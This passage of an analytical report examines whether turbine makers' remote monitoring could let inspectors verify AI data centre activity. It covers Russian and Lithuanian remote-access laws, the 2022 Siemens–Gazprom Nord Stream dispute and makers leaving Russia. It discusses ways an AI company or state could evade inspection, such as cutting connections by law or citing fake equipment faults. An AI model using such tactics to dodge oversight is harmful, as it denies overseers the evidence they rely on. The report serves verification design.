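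Longer interruptions are harder to hide. If a fault stopped the training for an hour, the battery would have to absorb 148 megawatt-hours to keep the turbines steady, more than 5,000 times as much as in the ten-second cycle. Most operators would reduce the turbines' output instead, and even five-minute readings would clearly show the drop.

### How much AI capacity has its own turbines

On-site turbines still power only a small part of the world's AI computing, although they are prominent in new American plans. Cleanview earlier found that projects planning their own power made up about 30% of planned data centre capacity in the United States. Bloomberg counted only 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating at data centres worldwide in March 2026. If AI data centres had 30 gigawatts of capacity at that time, which is a rough assumption, on-site gas would have been at most 7% of it. The true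 share would be lower if some of the gas plants served other kinds of data centre or were there as backup.

Those 2 gigawatts were concentrated in a few places. The 27 turbines at Southaven and the ten at Abilene had about 855 megawatts of capacity between them, or over 40% of the total, if Bloomberg's count included both. An inspector with access to those two campuses could therefore have covered a large part of the world's on-site gas power for data centres. This concentration may not last. If the 69 temporary turbines at Southaven were as large on average as the first 27, they alone came to nearly 1.3 gigawatts by July.

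The worldwide count also limits how much on-site gas power China could have had. Outside Southaven and Abilene, the count includes only about 1.1 gigawatts for the rest of the United States and every other country, so China's data centres together could have had no more than one large American campus is planning. The count may have missed some Chinese plants, and it wouldn't include any that burn coal. But unless it missed a lot of capacity, Chinese AI facilities got nearly all their electricity from the grid or from other kinds of generator in early 2026, and gas turbine makers could have told an inspector very little about them.

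## Russia and Lithuania restrict foreign makers' remote access

A government can forbid the operator and maker of a turbine in its country from sharing the turbine's readings, even if both want to. Russia and Lithuania have restricted foreign companies' remote access to power equipment. Russia's rules cover large turbines and transformers, and regulate in detail where the data may go. Lithuania's rules cover solar farms, wind farms and batteries, and mainly concern who can switch them off.

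### How Russia came to treat turbine data as sensitive

Realnoe Vremya's *At cyber crossroads* gives energy ministry figures from around 2019, when imports made up about 70% of Russia's gas turbines and 50 to 60% of various transformers. The software usually came from the machine's supplier. Mikhail Lifshits, chairman of the Russian engineering company ROTEC, told the newspaper that a power company that refused the maker's software would lose its warranty and then have trouble insuring the turbine.

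The ministry had decided some years earlier that makers should stop monitoring Russian turbines from abroad. UNIAN, citing the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that it did so because it wanted only Russian companies to have access to strategically important information. Siemens and GE accounted for about 70% of the Russian gas turbines monitored from abroad. Alstom, Solar Turbines, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Rolls-Royce monitored the rest.

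UNIAN's article is undated, but the decision probably dates from late 2014 or 2015. The article mentions Rolls-Royce's sale of its energy business in May 2014 and treats Alstom as separate from GE, which took over Alstom's turbine business in 2015. A government working group on replacing imported turbine technology worked out the details, so the ministry may have wanted to help Russian industry as well as protect secrets.

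Foreign monitoring continued after the decision. According to Realnoe Vremya, ministry officials asked power companies in 2015 whether it was safe to send data directly to makers, and whether a maker could take control of a turbine. The companies said the transfers were safe. Two years later, the power company TGC-16 installed a large GE turbine at a plant in Kazan, together with Predix, GE's software for collecting and analysing industrial data.

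Officials became more worried in the summer of 2017, after Siemens turbines were found in Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. The buyer was supposed to install them at Taman, on the Russian mainland. The Moscow Times' *Siemens cuts ties with Russian state companies over Crimea breach* (2017) reported that Siemens was pressing charges against the Russian contractor, Technopromexport, and suspending deliveries of power equipment to Russian state companies.

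The Crimean turbines show how little a purchase record proves. The record would have placed them at Taman, and Reuters reported that they might have been delivered to Crimea without Siemens' knowledge. A live connection might have exposed the move, but the Russians didn't need one to start the turbines. The state corporation Rostec started them itself, according to Realnoe Vremya. Stanislav Gyndenov, who runs the Russian firm Sitienergo, told the newspaper that his company had also used its own software to start Siemens turbines at another company's power stations after their warranties had expired. So a maker can't assume that an operator will need its help to start a turbine, although Gyndenov also called the ordinary Siemens turbine a "black box" to most Russian specialists.

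That year the deputy energy minister, Andrey Cherezov, warned that when data went abroad, somebody could remotely control Russian power equipment and even disable it. He added that foreign manufacturers did not deny this. The ministry had earlier objected that foreigners could read the data. Remote shutdown is a separate concern, and engineers can do much more about it.

### Order 1015

The resulting rules are in Order 1015 of 6 November 2018, the Russian Ministry of Energy's *Об утверждении требований в отношении базовых (обязательных) функций и информационной безопасности* (2018). (The title means "On approving requirements for basic (mandatory) functions and information security".) It took effect in August 2019 and covers remote monitoring systems on:

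- gas turbines of more than 25 megawatts each
- steam turbines of 5 megawatts or more, and the boilers that supply them
- hydroelectric turbines of 5 megawatts or more
- transformers of 110,000 volts or more that are rated above 63 MVA.

These thresholds would exclude much of the equipment that AI companies use. According to the ratings in the NAACP's complaint, none of the 27 turbines at xAI's Southaven plant exceeded 25 megawatts, although together they could produce 495. Four 60 MVA transformers supplying a data centre with 200 megawatts from the grid would also fall outside the order. The Abilene turbines average about 36 megawatts, so most or all of them would probably be covered. The ministry was presumably thinking of ordinary power stations, where the machines are larger.

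The order lists remote control among the basic functions in its definition of a monitoring system, so it was unclear whether the order covered systems that only collected readings. Polezhaev and Zavedenskaya report in *Analytic note. Review of the order of the Ministry of Energy* that specialists at the Russian firm UTSB asked the ministry, which replied that the order applied to systems both with and without remote control. The note gives GE's On-Site Monitor, the computer that feeds the Atlanta centre, as an example of a system the order could cover.

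Point 23 requires operators to collect, store and transmit the monitoring data using infrastructure in Russia. If the data travel over a public network, the operator must protect them with security products that have passed an official assessment. Under Point 24, any software that can remotely change a machine's settings or switch it off must pass a check for undeclared capabilities, meaning functions the supplier has hidden or failed to document. The ministry had already proposed that suppliers disclose their control code.

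The order puts these duties on the operator rather than the maker. The operator must also write a threat model for its monitoring system. The possible attackers it must consider include competitors, criminals, its own staff and the companies that made the hardware and software. A Russian customer's threat model would therefore list GE or Siemens as a potential attacker. The harms it must consider include unauthorised copying of data and replacement of true data with false, which would also worry an inspector.

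### Whether readings could still leave Russia

Point 23 doesn't mention processing. Polezhaev and Zavedenskaya conclude that a company could process the data outside Russia, as long as it collected, stored and transmitted them through Russian infrastructure. On that reading, an engineer in Atlanta could perhaps have analysed a Russian turbine's output as it arrived. Keeping a permanent archive in Atlanta, as GE does for its other customers, would be harder to defend, because that would mean storing the data outside Russia. Without that archive, an inspector who wanted last month's readings would need access to the server in Russia.

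The order contains no outright ban on sending copies abroad, but the certification requirement would have made it very difficult for a maker to get a new connection to a foreign centre approved. An operator can't put a monitoring system into service without a certificate of compliance, and the ministry confirmed that the certificate must cover the service company's processing server as well as the server at the power station. The two analysts say a server abroad can't be certified under the relevant Russian security rules. The certified encryption tools are also difficult to use outside the country, because Russia controls their import and export.

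Practice seems to have been looser than the order. RBC Ukraine's *General Electric stops servicing gas turbines in Russia* reported that GE closed access to its monitoring system from Russia only in June 2023, when it stopped servicing gas turbines there, so some GE monitoring evidently continued after the order. Service contracts in Russia still usually included remote monitoring at that time, according to tek-all.ru's *From June 18, US sanctions may close Western companies from working* (2023).

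It is unclear how GE and its customers reconciled this with Order 1015. GE may have moved its storage to Russia. The customers may have used systems that were already running when the order took effect, so a missing certificate could not block their start-up. The ministry may also not have enforced the rules strictly. Yevgeny Grabchak, the ministry official responsible for operational control, told an interviewer that the state did not aim to ban foreign software completely and that it made sense to keep working with companies that were open about their products.

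Russian companies were meanwhile building a replacement. ROTEC launched a monitoring system called Prana, which tracks more than 500 readings and had 3.5 gigawatts of equipment connected to it by the time of Realnoe Vremya's article. Its customers included Gazprom's power subsidiary. If an operator switches from GE to Prana, a Russian company holds the turbine's load history. An inspector from another country would then have to rely on a company that answers to the Russian government, which would be a serious weakness if that government were under suspicion.

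### Lithuania's law on Chinese access

On 12 November 2024 Lithuania's parliament voted by 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to keep Chinese companies out of the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts, as LRT (2024) reported. Lithuania had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above that size, some with Chinese control systems that could be operated remotely. Deputy energy minister Inga Žilienė told parliament that the aim was to reduce threats to the operation of the electricity system.

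The law bars remote access by entities from any country that Lithuania's National Security Strategy lists as a threat, including China. *Lithuanian parliament bans remote access of companies from China*, published by ESMC, a trade association of European solar manufacturers, describes the forbidden access as the kind that would let those entities remotely adjust a plant's power or turn the plant on and off. ESMC had campaigned about this risk, and its members compete with Chinese companies.

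On that description, the Lithuanian law restricts control, so a Chinese company that received readings through equipment with no way to send commands back would apparently not break it. Russia's order restricts the data, whether or not the maker can control anything. An inspector needs only the readings, and so would much prefer the Lithuanian approach. But a cautious operator might still cut the whole connection if that were simpler than proving that it carried no commands.

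Lithuania also considered banning Chinese equipment from solar and wind parks entirely but dropped the idea, partly because the equipment is cheap, according to pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* and a later article from the same publication. Owners may still buy and install the equipment. The maker can't connect to it directly to update it, maintain it or change its settings, but can apparently still provide these services through a third party. That third party could be another source of operating data, much as a turbine's packager or service company can be.

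New plants had to comply from 1 May 2025 and existing ones from 1 May 2026, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024). By June 2026 grid operators could disconnect solar plants that didn't comply, according to *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026). The energy regulator, VERT, also began requiring audits of power plants above 100 kilowatts that spring, according to kl.lt's *Kaip vyksta saulės elektrinių auditai?* ("How do audits of solar plants work?"). It is unclear how many plants, if any, the grid operators have disconnected.

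| | Russia, Order 1015 | Lithuania, 2024 law |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Turbines, boilers and large transformers | Solar farms, wind farms and batteries |
| Threshold | More than 25 MW for a gas turbine | More than 100 kW |
| Whose access | Any monitoring company | Companies from countries listed as threats |
| Main restriction | Where operators keep and send data | Remote control |
| In force | August 2019 | May 2025 for new plants, May 2026 for existing ones |

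Lithuania's law doesn't cover gas turbines or transformers, so it would not affect GE Vernova's connection to a turbine. The United States is also unlikely to be added to the list of threats. The law could affect an AI data centre with a Chinese battery, since the batteries that smooth the power swings of AI training are often far larger than 100 kilowatts.

### The security case for these rules

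Governments have good reasons to worry about remote control. Lifshits said that a foreign supplier could shut down a power unit if it wanted to, and that his own engineers were "literally sitting in the brains of the turbine". He sells a competing product, so he benefits from this fear, but he was also describing what his own system can do. GE Vernova also openly offers to tune turbines remotely.

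The danger grows with the number of machines that one company can reach. Losing one small solar farm would hardly matter to the grid, but losing hundreds in the same second could cause a blackout. Lithuania's thousand or more plants each exceed 100 kilowatts, so together they must have at least 100 megawatts of capacity. The true figure is much higher, because a single solar plant in the Molėtai region has 100 megawatts, according to IEA PVPS's *Lithuania 2025 Country Update*. GE's Atlanta centre oversaw turbines with more than 200 gigawatts of capacity in 2018. If an attacker could have sent commands through it, no grid operator would have had enough spare capacity to cover the loss.

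Even an honest maker can put all its customers at risk at once if its server is badly protected. In October 2026, *Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026) described a login flaw in the cloud service of Sungrow, a Chinese maker of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. A hacker reached solar plants without a password, and the flaw exposed even administrators' accounts. Sungrow has since fixed it.

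Barring foreign makers leaves other routes of attack open, though. Casey (2026) reported the same month, in *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*, that a Dutch team had found almost 8,000 European solar systems that outsiders could reach over the internet. Such systems are vulnerable whatever the maker's nationality. Stuxnet, a computer worm often cited in Russia as an example of the danger of foreign equipment, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges through their Siemens controllers. According to the security company Kaspersky, whose findings Realnoe Vremya summarises, the attack began with five companies that worked with the enrichment plant, and cutting Siemens off from the controllers would not have prevented it.

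An operator that loses a monitoring service like GE's because of these restrictions will miss some faults unless it can find an equally good replacement. Ayrat Shagiyev, a security specialist at TGC-16, warned that power companies would "go back to the Stone Age" if Russia banned foreign software abruptly.

One-way hardware of the kind sold for GE's on-site monitors largely resolves the objection about control, but no device resolves Russia's original objection, that foreigners shouldn't have the information at all. Turbine readings from a whole country would show which power stations were running near their limits, and so where an attack would do the most damage. Readings from an AI campus would show when the site expanded, when it broke down and possibly when it was training a model. A government that considered the campus a strategic asset might well want to keep that secret even if it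 were complying with all its agreements.

### Closing the connection by law

A state that expects other governments to monitor its AI facilities through a maker's remote connection can close that connection by regulation and cite respectable precedents. China, for example, could adopt a version of Lithuania's law that lists the United States as a threat, or require all turbine data to stay on Chinese servers. Neither measure would require China to admit that it was hiding something, and it might have nothing to hide.

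A general rule also makes the silence that follows much less informative. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5% chance that a particular site is breaking an agreement. Suppose too that 80% of violators would cut the maker's connection, and that 2% of honest sites lose theirs for ordinary reasons. If the readings stop, the chance that the site is breaking the agreement rises to:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.040 ÷ 0.059 = 68%

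That would easily justify a visit. But if a law requires every site to disconnect, honest and dishonest operators alike stop sending readings, and the chance stays at 5%. The inspector then loses both the readings and the warning that missing readings would have given.

The law itself would be weak evidence about the government's intentions. Lithuania passed its law for ordinary security reasons, and Russia's officials seem to have had several motives.

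A government can't easily restrict foreign makers' remote access in secret. Russia published Order 1015 on 18 February 2019, six months before it took effect, and Lithuania gave existing plants almost 18 months. Other governments would have had time to object or to arrange a different source of evidence. If an AI agreement required its members to keep remote connections open, passing a law against them would be an open breach.

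The maker might also keep some of its other sources of information. Neither Order 1015 nor the Lithuanian law bars owners from buying spare parts abroad, and GE kept repairing turbines in Russia for almost four years after the order took effect. Its engineers could still have read the count of fired hours during an inspection, though perhaps many months after a turbine first started.

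## Siemens Energy disputes Gazprom's account of Nord Stream 1, 2022

Turbine makers seldom speak publicly about the condition of a customer's machines, and the confidentiality terms in GE's Georgia and Riga contracts would discourage it. Siemens Energy did so repeatedly in the summer of 2022, when Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, was cutting supplies to Germany. Gazprom blamed the cuts on Siemens turbines, which it said were faulty or overdue for repair. Siemens Energy answered that it knew of no technical reason for the cuts.

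The turbines were at Portovaya, a compressor station near Vyborg that pushed gas into the Nord Stream 1 pipeline under the Baltic Sea. They burned fuel like turbines at a power station, but each drove a compressor instead of a generator. COMPRESSORtech2's *Nord Stream flows below capacity amid turbine standoff* lists six 52-megawatt units and two 27-megawatt units. The larger model, the SGT-A65, derives from an aircraft engine and also comes in a version that generates electricity.

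### The contract and the overhauls

Arne Wohlschlegel, the head of Siemens Energy Canada, told Canadian MPs in October 2022 that a long-term maintenance contract from 2012 covered the turbines (House of Commons of Canada, 2022). He said each turbine needed an overhaul after about 25,000 hours, or every three to four years, and only one workshop in the world, in Montreal, could do the work. The turbines went there in rotation while others ran.

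One of the turbines, number 073, was in Montreal when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Canada sanctioned Gazprom, so Siemens Energy stopped work on the turbine and locked it in storage.

### How the flow fell

Nord Stream needed five of the large turbines to carry its full 167 million cubic metres of gas a day, with the sixth as a spare, according to S&P Global's *Russia's Gazprom says other Nord Stream gas turbines also face sanctions block* (2022). Each turbine therefore accounted for about 33 million cubic metres. Gazprom reduced the flow in steps:

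| Date in 2022 | Gazprom's reason | Flow, million m³ a day | Share of capacity | Equivalent number of large turbines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Turbine 073 not returned, others worn or faulty | 100 | 60% | 3 |
| 16 June | Another turbine at its overhaul limit | 67 | 40% | 2 |
| 27 July | Another turbine at its overhaul limit | 33 | 20% | 1 |
| 31 August | Three days of maintenance on the last turbine | 0 | 0% | 0 |
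| 2 September | Oil leak in that turbine, so no restart | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The steps in the gas flow match the number of turbines Gazprom said it could use, but they would look the same if Gazprom had chosen how many to run, so the flow alone can't show which account was right.

Anyone could find out whether gas was moving without Siemens Energy. The pipeline company, Nord Stream AG, published hourly figures, which S&P Global (2022) used to report that the flow had returned to about 66 million cubic metres a day on 21 July, after the pipeline's annual maintenance. Gazprom owned 51% of Nord Stream AG, so the figures weren't fully independent, but European buyers also reported receiving less gas than they had ordered (Stern, Yafimava and Ason, 2024, *The Uniper-Gazprom Arbitration Ruling*).

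The measured flow was also more reliable than the published plans. On 2 September, bookings on Nord Stream's website suggested that gas would flow again the next morning. The next day's data showed no flow, according to S&P Global's *EU slams Nord Stream gas link closure as Gazprom doubles down* (2022).

The public therefore knew whether the turbines were running and at what load. People disagreed about why they had stopped, and Siemens Energy, as the manufacturer, could add information about that.

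### The turbine from Montreal

Canada issued a permit on 9 July for Siemens Energy to return turbine 073. The permit covered six turbines in all, according to National Observer's *Canada's foreign affairs committee will discuss Russia turbine export at special meeting* (2022). Siemens Energy finished the overhaul and shipped the turbine to Germany that month, but Gazprom refused to accept it.

Gazprom objected that its contract was with a British subsidiary of Siemens Energy, while the Canadian permit named the Canadian one. It also said that it had expected the turbine to come directly from Canada, and that sending it through Germany raised questions about EU sanctions. Gazprom wanted written assurances from the EU and Britain, and feared that Canada might revoke the permit and leave it with nowhere to service its other turbines. Siemens Energy replied that German officials had already supplied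 the export papers and that only Gazprom's import documents were missing, according to Offshore's *Gazprom, Siemens Energy disagree on Nord Stream 1 turbine issue*.

Some of Gazprom's worries were reasonable. At the October hearing, one MP argued that the government should cancel the permits for the remaining five turbines. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *The Curious Incident of the Nord Stream Gas Turbine* warned in July that the technical and legal issues were very complex.

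The missing turbine is still a poor explanation for the June cut. A spokesperson for Germany's economy ministry told reporters that Gazprom was due to use it only from September, according to Hart Energy. Wohlschlegel's testimony fits this timing. He told the MPs that Gazprom's warning, which reached his company through the German government in May, was about keeping the pipeline running in the autumn. Both accounts came from or through Gazprom's opponents in the dispute.

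Canada and Germany also tested Gazprom's explanation by sending the turbine back. If the lack of a turbine was holding up the gas, Gazprom should have been eager to collect it, because one more large turbine would have doubled the flow in August from 20% of capacity to 40%. Gazprom's refusal to take it is better evidence than anyone's opinion of its motives, although fear of sanctions could explain part of the refusal.

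### Turbines at their overhaul limits

Gazprom has a stronger case on the two turbines it stopped in June and July. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, Gazprom said that the first had run for its full permitted time between overhauls and that an order from Russia's industrial safety regulator required the shutdown. Asked whether the Nord Stream turbines had exceeded their 25,000 hours, Wohlschlegel said they were scheduled to be "around those hours". He added that a turbine that isn't maintained will eventually fail, though it is hard to predict when.

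Some contracts allow a delay. A 10% allowance like the one JEA wanted would have given a turbine at Portovaya another 2,500 hours, enough for one that stopped in mid-June to run until late September. It is unclear whether Gazprom's contract or its regulator permitted this.

Neither company seems to have published the turbines' hour counts. A count of 25,000 would have supported Gazprom, while 18,000 would have badly damaged its case. The maker could also have checked the count against wear on the parts once a turbine reached Montreal, but Gazprom wouldn't send any more turbines there without the assurances it wanted.

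### The oil leak

On 2 September Gazprom reported oil around the cable connections of the shaft-speed sensors in compressor unit 24, the last unit in service. It also wrote to Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, about the fault, according to TASS. Gazprom published a picture of what it described as the leaked oil, TimesLIVE reported.

TASS's *Oil leak is system failure of Siemens units at Nord Stream* and Cyprus Mail reported Gazprom's further arguments three days later. Siemens Energy's replies appeared in The Business Standard's *Russia's Gazprom says Siemens Energy ready to fix Nord Stream fault* and OE Digital's *Gazprom CEO Says 'Sanctions confusion' Means Siemens Cannot Service Nord Stream 1*, among others. The two accounts compare as follows:

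| Point in dispute | Gazprom | Siemens Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Siemens staff took part and signed the leak report | The company was not involved in the maintenance |
| Danger | Risk of fire or explosion | Such leaks do not normally affect a turbine's operation |
| Repair | Only possible in a specialised workshop | Technicians can seal the leak on site |
| Other turbines | All need repair or an overhaul, or are abroad | Enough others are available at the station |
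| Who must act | Siemens, under the existing contract | Gazprom, which has not ordered the work |
| Sanctions | They prevent proper maintenance | They explicitly exclude maintenance |

The companies may disagree less about the inspection than it seems, because an engineer can sign a report that oil is present without agreeing that the turbine has to stop, and can attend an inspection without a contract to repair anything. It is also unclear whom Gazprom meant by "Siemens", since Siemens Energy had been a separate company from Siemens since 2020 and Gazprom had been sending its complaints to what it called Siemens's Russian office. Publishing the signed page would have shown who signed it and what they had agreed to.

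Gazprom's description of the repair changed as well. On 2 September it cited Siemens as saying the work needed a specialised workshop. On 5 September it quoted Siemens Energy as saying only "a specialised repair company" could eliminate the causes of the leak. The second version is compatible with Siemens Energy's position, because the company's own technicians could be the specialists and do the work at Portovaya.

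Neither side has published the contract that determines whether Gazprom had to place an order. Wohlschlegel referred to individual "repair orders" under the 2012 agreement, which suggests that Siemens Energy needed a request for each job. Gazprom had said in August that Siemens's engineers were free to come to the station, so each company could say that it was waiting for the other.

### What Siemens Energy's judgement rested on

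Siemens Energy doesn't seem to have had live data, which would have shown whether the turbines were working normally. EnergyNow's *Gazprom, Siemens Spar Over Turbine Maintenance Slowing Gas Flows* (2022) reports that on 27 July the company told reporters it had no access to the turbines and had received no damage reports, so it assumed they were working normally.

The assumption was weak, because an operator can fail to report a fault. Gazprom's deputy chief executive, Vitaly Markelov, replied two days later that the company had sent ten letters about problems and that Siemens had fixed no more than a quarter of them, Rappler reported. The companies disagreed about whether Gazprom had reported any faults, let alone whether the faults were real. The letters may have gone to the Russian office without reaching the people who wrote Siemens Energy's statement.

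Markelov later said that turbines 072, 074 and 121 were waiting for overhauls, and that 075, 076 and 120 had 11 emergency failures between them in May and June (S&P Global, *Russia reiterates demand for Nord Stream gas turbine sanctions assurances*, 2022). By this account, with 073 in Germany, only 071 was left to keep the pipeline running in August.

Remote monitoring could have confirmed or refuted much of this list. If the emergency failures were sudden stops, a system like GE's would have recorded each one in detail. Without such data, Siemens Energy had little basis for saying that other turbines at Portovaya were available. It may have meant the four back-up turbines that COMPRESSORtech2 mentions, but it needed to know their condition as well as their number.

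Siemens Energy had a better basis for its judgement on the leak, because it could know the turbine's design and service history without being at Portovaya. TASS's *Siemens Energy says no technical reasons for stopping Nord Stream operation* quotes a spokesperson as saying on 2 September that sealing such leaks was routine and that earlier ones had not led to a shutdown.

Over the following weekend Siemens Energy also received some information about this particular leak. Its statement of 6 September, which BusinessLIVE quotes, relied on "the finding communicated to us" and reached the same conclusion as before. The version Reuters published adds that the assessment would stand "until further notice", which left room for new facts. Siemens Energy was in effect judging the leak from information it had been given, without examining the turbine itself. If that information was incomplete, for example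 because it left out oil close to a hot surface, the conclusion could have been wrong.

Even so, the maker's statement was useful evidence, because without it outsiders would have had only Gazprom's word that the leak was too dangerous to ignore. The maker had seen similar leaks before, and its claim was specific enough for other engineers to dispute. Gazprom itself cited a Siemens signature and Siemens's supposed advice on the repair, so both sides evidently expected people to believe the maker.

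Germany's Federal Network Agency also concluded that the defects were no reason to stop the pipeline, according to RFE/RL. This may not be independent confirmation, because the agency may have taken its technical view from Siemens Energy.

Siemens Energy couldn't explain Gazprom's motives. After the G7 countries agreed on a plan to cap the price of Russian oil, Gazprom announced that the pipeline would stay shut, and European officials accused it of using gas as a weapon. The timing supports their suspicion, but turbine engineers have no special knowledge of Gazprom's motives. When asked, Wohlschlegel said he had no inside information on whether returning the turbine would keep the pipeline running.

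### Why the gas did not return

Siemens Energy could offer to seal the leak, but only Gazprom could let Siemens technicians in and restart the turbine. On 5 September, Gazprom announced that Russian regulators had formally warned that Portovaya no longer met safety requirements, and argued that running the turbine would break the law. Siemens Energy's opinion could not overrule a Russian regulator, whether or not that regulator was independent.

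Explosions damaged the Nord Stream pipelines on 26 September, and after that a working turbine would not have restored the gas flow. Turbine 073 was still in Germany in October.

An AI company could use a technical fault in a similar way. Suppose it had agreed to send turbine readings to an inspector, then reported that the on-site monitor had broken and that sanctions prevented the maker from replacing it. The maker could reply that the part was in stock and that a technician could fit it in an afternoon. The excuse would then be much less believable, but the inspector still wouldn't have any readings. An agreement would need to set a deadline for repairs and a consequence for missing it, such as a site inspection.

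### The maker's own interests

Siemens Energy was a party to the dispute and had several interests in disputing Gazprom's account. Gazprom was accusing it of breaking the contract, and Siemens Energy might have owed Gazprom money if the late return of turbine 073 had caused the cuts. Wohlschlegel declined to tell the MPs what penalties the contract contained. Gazprom had also called the leak a systemic defect, which could worry other owners of the same model.

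Siemens Energy's position was also close to the German government's. S&P Global's *Germany waiting for Russian go-ahead to return Nord Stream gas turbine* (2022) reports that Bruch, at a press conference beside Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the stranded turbine, said returning it was in the company's "best interest, with support from the German government".

Siemens Energy had other interests that gave it reasons to avoid a quarrel with Moscow, and it might well have preferred to say nothing. The Gazprom contract was still active in October, and Bruch was still talking to Gazprom at the end of September (Steitz, 2022, *Siemens Energy Sees No Signs of Movement on Portovaya Turbine Delivery*). Siemens Energy was also leaving Russia, where other makers were withdrawing their services, and it later said that the sale of its local holding company still needed the Russian president's approval.

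Wohlschlegel said the Gazprom work made up a fraction of a per cent of Siemens Energy Canada's annual revenue. But he was speaking only for the Canadian company, and the British subsidiary that held the contract may have had more to lose.

Siemens Energy's statements are most credible where they didn't help its case. Wohlschlegel's testimony on overhaul hours partly supported Gazprom. The company also said technicians could seal the leak on site, which would have brought it less work than a workshop repair, although saying so helped defend the turbine's reputation. Its claim that other turbines were available helped the company and had little visible evidence to support it, so an inspector should give it much less weight.

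Gazprom had far more at stake. On 14 July it had sent its European buyers a letter declaring *force majeure*, a legal claim that events outside its control excused it from delivering gas. Gazprom initially based the claim on the interrupted turbine repairs. If the claim failed, it could owe its buyers damages. In June 2024 an arbitration tribunal awarded one German buyer, Uniper, more than €13 billion for undelivered gas.

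The tribunal's award doesn't settle the argument about the turbines. It is unpublished, and Stern and colleagues found strong signs that Gazprom took no part in the case. It is therefore unclear whether the tribunal considered Siemens Energy's view of the leak, or whether anyone challenged that view during the proceedings.

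## Makers withdraw service from Russian power and gas plants, 2022 to 2026

Siemens Energy was selling its Russian business while it argued with Gazprom about Portovaya. Baker Hughes reportedly pulled its engineers out of Russia's gas export plants in June 2022, and GE stopped servicing Russian power stations a year later. These withdrawals put pressure on plants that depended on foreign machines, but they also removed the staff, and perhaps the data connections, that let the makers see whether those plants were running.

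Most of the plants already operating seem to have kept running. Russia is therefore a useful test of how much a maker can achieve by refusing service, and of who still knows what a plant is doing after the maker has left.

### GE leaves in two steps

GE suspended its Russian operations in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, but promised to keep supporting existing power services (Interfax, *GE suspends operations in Russia, but to continue supporting existing power services*, 2022), an exception that lasted fifteen months.

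The US Treasury's sanctions office signed the *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (OFAC, 2023) on 19 May 2023. It prohibits American companies from supplying architecture or engineering services to anyone in Russia without a licence, and it took effect on 18 June. GE stopped servicing gas turbines at Russian power stations the next day, according to the Russian business newspaper Kommersant. Power Technology (2023) reported that GE confirmed it would no longer provide engineering services in the country. In *GE stops servicing gas power turbines in Russia* (Flin, 2023), however, a GE spokesperson says only that the company was evaluating the effect of the sanctions and discussing compliance with the authorities.

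GE's gas turbines in Russia had a total capacity of about 5 gigawatts, and the power units containing them had 8 gigawatts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2023). The difference is presumably the steam turbines that many plants run on the heat in a gas turbine's exhaust. If the gas turbine stops, the steam turbine loses its heat and usually has to stop too, so GE's service mattered to all 8 gigawatts, about 3% of the capacity on Russia's main grid.

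The largest turbines were the most vulnerable to the loss of service. RBC Ukraine named the 9FA turbines at two power stations owned by Unipro, a 9FB at the Sredneuralskaya plant, and the 405-megawatt H-class turbine that TGC-16 installed at Kazan in 2017. The Kazan turbine is the only one of its class in Russia, so TGC-16 can't borrow parts from another Russian plant, and no Russian manufacturer planned to build anything similar. It is unclear how TGC-16 has maintained the turbine since GE left.

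Long contracts did not protect plants from losing service. In a press release, GE (2015) announced a 16-year service agreement for another power station in Kazan. The station's owner chose GE partly because the owner had little experience of maintaining GE turbines. If the agreement was still running in June 2023, it had about half its term left.

### Whether GE still received readings

TASS's *General Electric discontinues servicing equipment in Russia effective June 19* reports that, according to Kommersant's sources, GE also cut off access to its monitoring system without explanation. RBC Ukraine reports that GE closed access from Russian territory. Both accounts describe a loss of access for customers, in which Russian engineers could no longer log in to see GE's analysis of a turbine. Readings travel the other way, from the computer at the plant to GE, and it is unclear whether GE stopped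 receiving them.

The sanctions didn't obviously require GE to shut down the whole connection. OFAC's determination bans the supply of services to people in Russia, and a company that only receives a temperature reading supplies no service. But studying the reading and warning the customer about a failing bearing would probably count as an engineering service. GE's lawyers may well have preferred to shut down the connection rather than rely on that distinction.

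The plants had little reason to keep sending data, because they would get no warnings in return and Order 1015 already required operators to consider the makers of their monitoring systems as possible attackers. An operator could unplug GE's on-site computer in a minute. The readings therefore probably stopped at most plants soon after the service did, but neither GE nor its customers seem to have confirmed this.

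GE presumably kept its archive, so an engineer who later read a turbine's fired-hours counter could subtract GE's last reading to find how long the turbine had run in between.

GE also still owned part of a company that went on servicing GE turbines in Russia. Inter RAO, a large Russian power company, held 50.99% of this joint venture, Russian Gas Turbines, and GE held the rest. Interfax's *Inter RAO to retain servicing under GE JV* (2023) quotes Inter RAO's chief executive, Boris Kovalchuk, as saying in August 2023 that the venture was still doing servicing work. He expected the partners to discuss its future in 2024. OFAC's determination exempts services to Russian companies that Americans own or control, but Inter RAO had the majority, so GE's own engineers probably couldn't have helped under that exemption. GE may have received the venture's accounts as a shareholder, but they would be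 a poor substitute for a count of fired hours.

### Siemens Energy sells its service business

Siemens Energy's exit left Russia with a working service company. The company said that EU sanctions began to seriously affect its Russian business after 10 July 2022 and made it unviable (Interfax, *Siemens Energy starts restructuring business in Russia*, 2022). In October, Inter RAO took over Siemens Energy's 65% stake in STGT, a joint venture that serviced gas turbines. The Russian turbine builder Power Machines kept the other 35%.

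In Interfax's *Inter RAO acquires power engineering assets of Siemens Energy in Russia*, an Inter RAO representative said that one goal of the purchase was to organise inspections of foreign gas turbines, which were impossible at the time because specialists and companies had left. This is good evidence that the withdrawals hurt at first, because Inter RAO was describing a problem it wanted to solve rather than complaining about sanctions. However, the comment also promoted the deal, since a shortage of inspections would bring the new subsidiary customers.

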